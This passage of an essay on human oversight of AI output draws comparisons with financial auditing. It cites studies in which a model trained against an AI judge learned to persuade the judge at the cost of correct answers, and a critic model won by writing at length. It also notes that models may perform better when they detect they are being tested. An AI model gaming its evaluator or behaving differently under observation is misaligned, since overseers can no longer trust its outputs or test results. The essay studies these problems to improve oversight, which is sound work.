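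Training can add new errors as well as leave old ones in place. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its answer correct. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, so the model was learning to convince the judge. No people took part, but a company that trains a model on human ratings could have the same problem.

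The researchers then also trained the model to play a critic, which argued that each answer was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. But the critic was rewarded for persuading the judge, and in early tests it won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favored long arguments. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also kept the critic from explaining some points properly.

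This is the most serious difference from auditing, and it makes the argument's conclusion more worrying. Planted errors would not fully measure the danger, because nobody selected them for escaping the checker's notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a system may also do better in a test than in real use.

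### Volume and responsibility

An AI system can produce more in an hour than a person can read in a year, so overseers need sampling and triage even more than auditors do. But high volume also makes overseers easier to test. If errors were planted at the rate airports use, an overseer who reviews 300 short outputs a day would see about nine of them a day, as many as an audit manager might see in a year. That would be enough to give the overseer a fairly reliable score in under three weeks.

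Auditors have more to lose than paid raters, who risk little more than their jobs. Auditors sign their opinions, and regulators can punish them for careless work. If accountability makes people check more carefully, auditing experiments may understate how much overseers of AI will miss. But making overseers liable would help only if they could do something about the errors. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which an organization gives people responsibility for preventing harm but not the means to do it.

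### Checks that a machine can run

A program can often establish whether code works or a proof is valid, but not whether a bank's loan-loss reserve is right. An overseer's alertness matters less when a program can do the checking, because the program's result isn't affected by fatigue or by how confident an explanation sounds.

Somebody still has to make sure that the check tests the right thing. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated a study in which AI reviewers seemed to reject a large share of correct programs when they had to explain and fix the faults they found. For one well-known set of programming problems, the code meant to verify the programs had never run the tests. Some programs labeled correct were therefore wrong, and the reviewers had been right to reject them. Correcting the labels in Farrag's repetition lowered the apparent rate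 of wrongful rejection from 20.3% to 5.9%.

In Farrag's study, when the AI reviewers correctly rejected a program, their proposed repair passed the tests in 93.1% of cases. A person can confirm such a repair by running the tests, without having to judge the reviewer's explanation. But tests cover only what the people who wrote them thought of, and the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* had passed the automatic checks.

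### Taking people out of the cases that AI judges better

One reply to the whole argument is that people should not check most of these cases. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on companies' use of AI agents, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Agarwal and colleagues got their best results by letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about. If a person would only make those decisions worse, it doesn't matter whether AI makes that person less skeptical.

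DeepMind's results support this reply but also show its limits. The AI judged 1,638 sentences alone and, based on the paper's totals, got about 125 wrong. People with quotations judged the other 280 and got about 43 wrong. So about three-quarters of the combined system's errors were in sentences that no person looked at. Even if people had judged their share perfectly, the combined system would have been right only 93.5% of the time.

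Sending people back to check the confident cases in the ordinary way would not fix this. On those sentences the AI was right about 92% of the time, and the majority vote of unaided people about 82%. If their mistakes were independent, the AI would be right in nearly three out of four disagreements, so always siding with the people would add more errors than it removed.

People can do more good by checking a small random sample much more carefully, as the expert raters did when they settled the right answers for the experiment. A sample of 200 confident verdicts should contain about 15 errors. If it contained 30, the supervisor would know that the AI's confidence was no longer reliable and could look for what the errors had in common. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, because it aims to correct the system rather than a single output. Its weakness is that it needs experts,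 and Jain and colleagues expect reliable expert answers to become harder to collect as AI improves.

Some questions, such as how a school should treat a borderline exam script, also depend entirely on what people want. Jain and colleagues argue that people remain, by definition, the better judges of these questions. They also argue against relying entirely on AI raters, because a record of accuracy can't rule out that the raters might one day manipulate their ratings.

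These jobs require skill, and newcomers may struggle to acquire it, just as junior auditors do when software takes over the simple tasks. DeepMind's participants became much better at fact-checking by judging sentences of all kinds, but newcomers who get only the cases the AI is unsure about will have to learn from hard ones.
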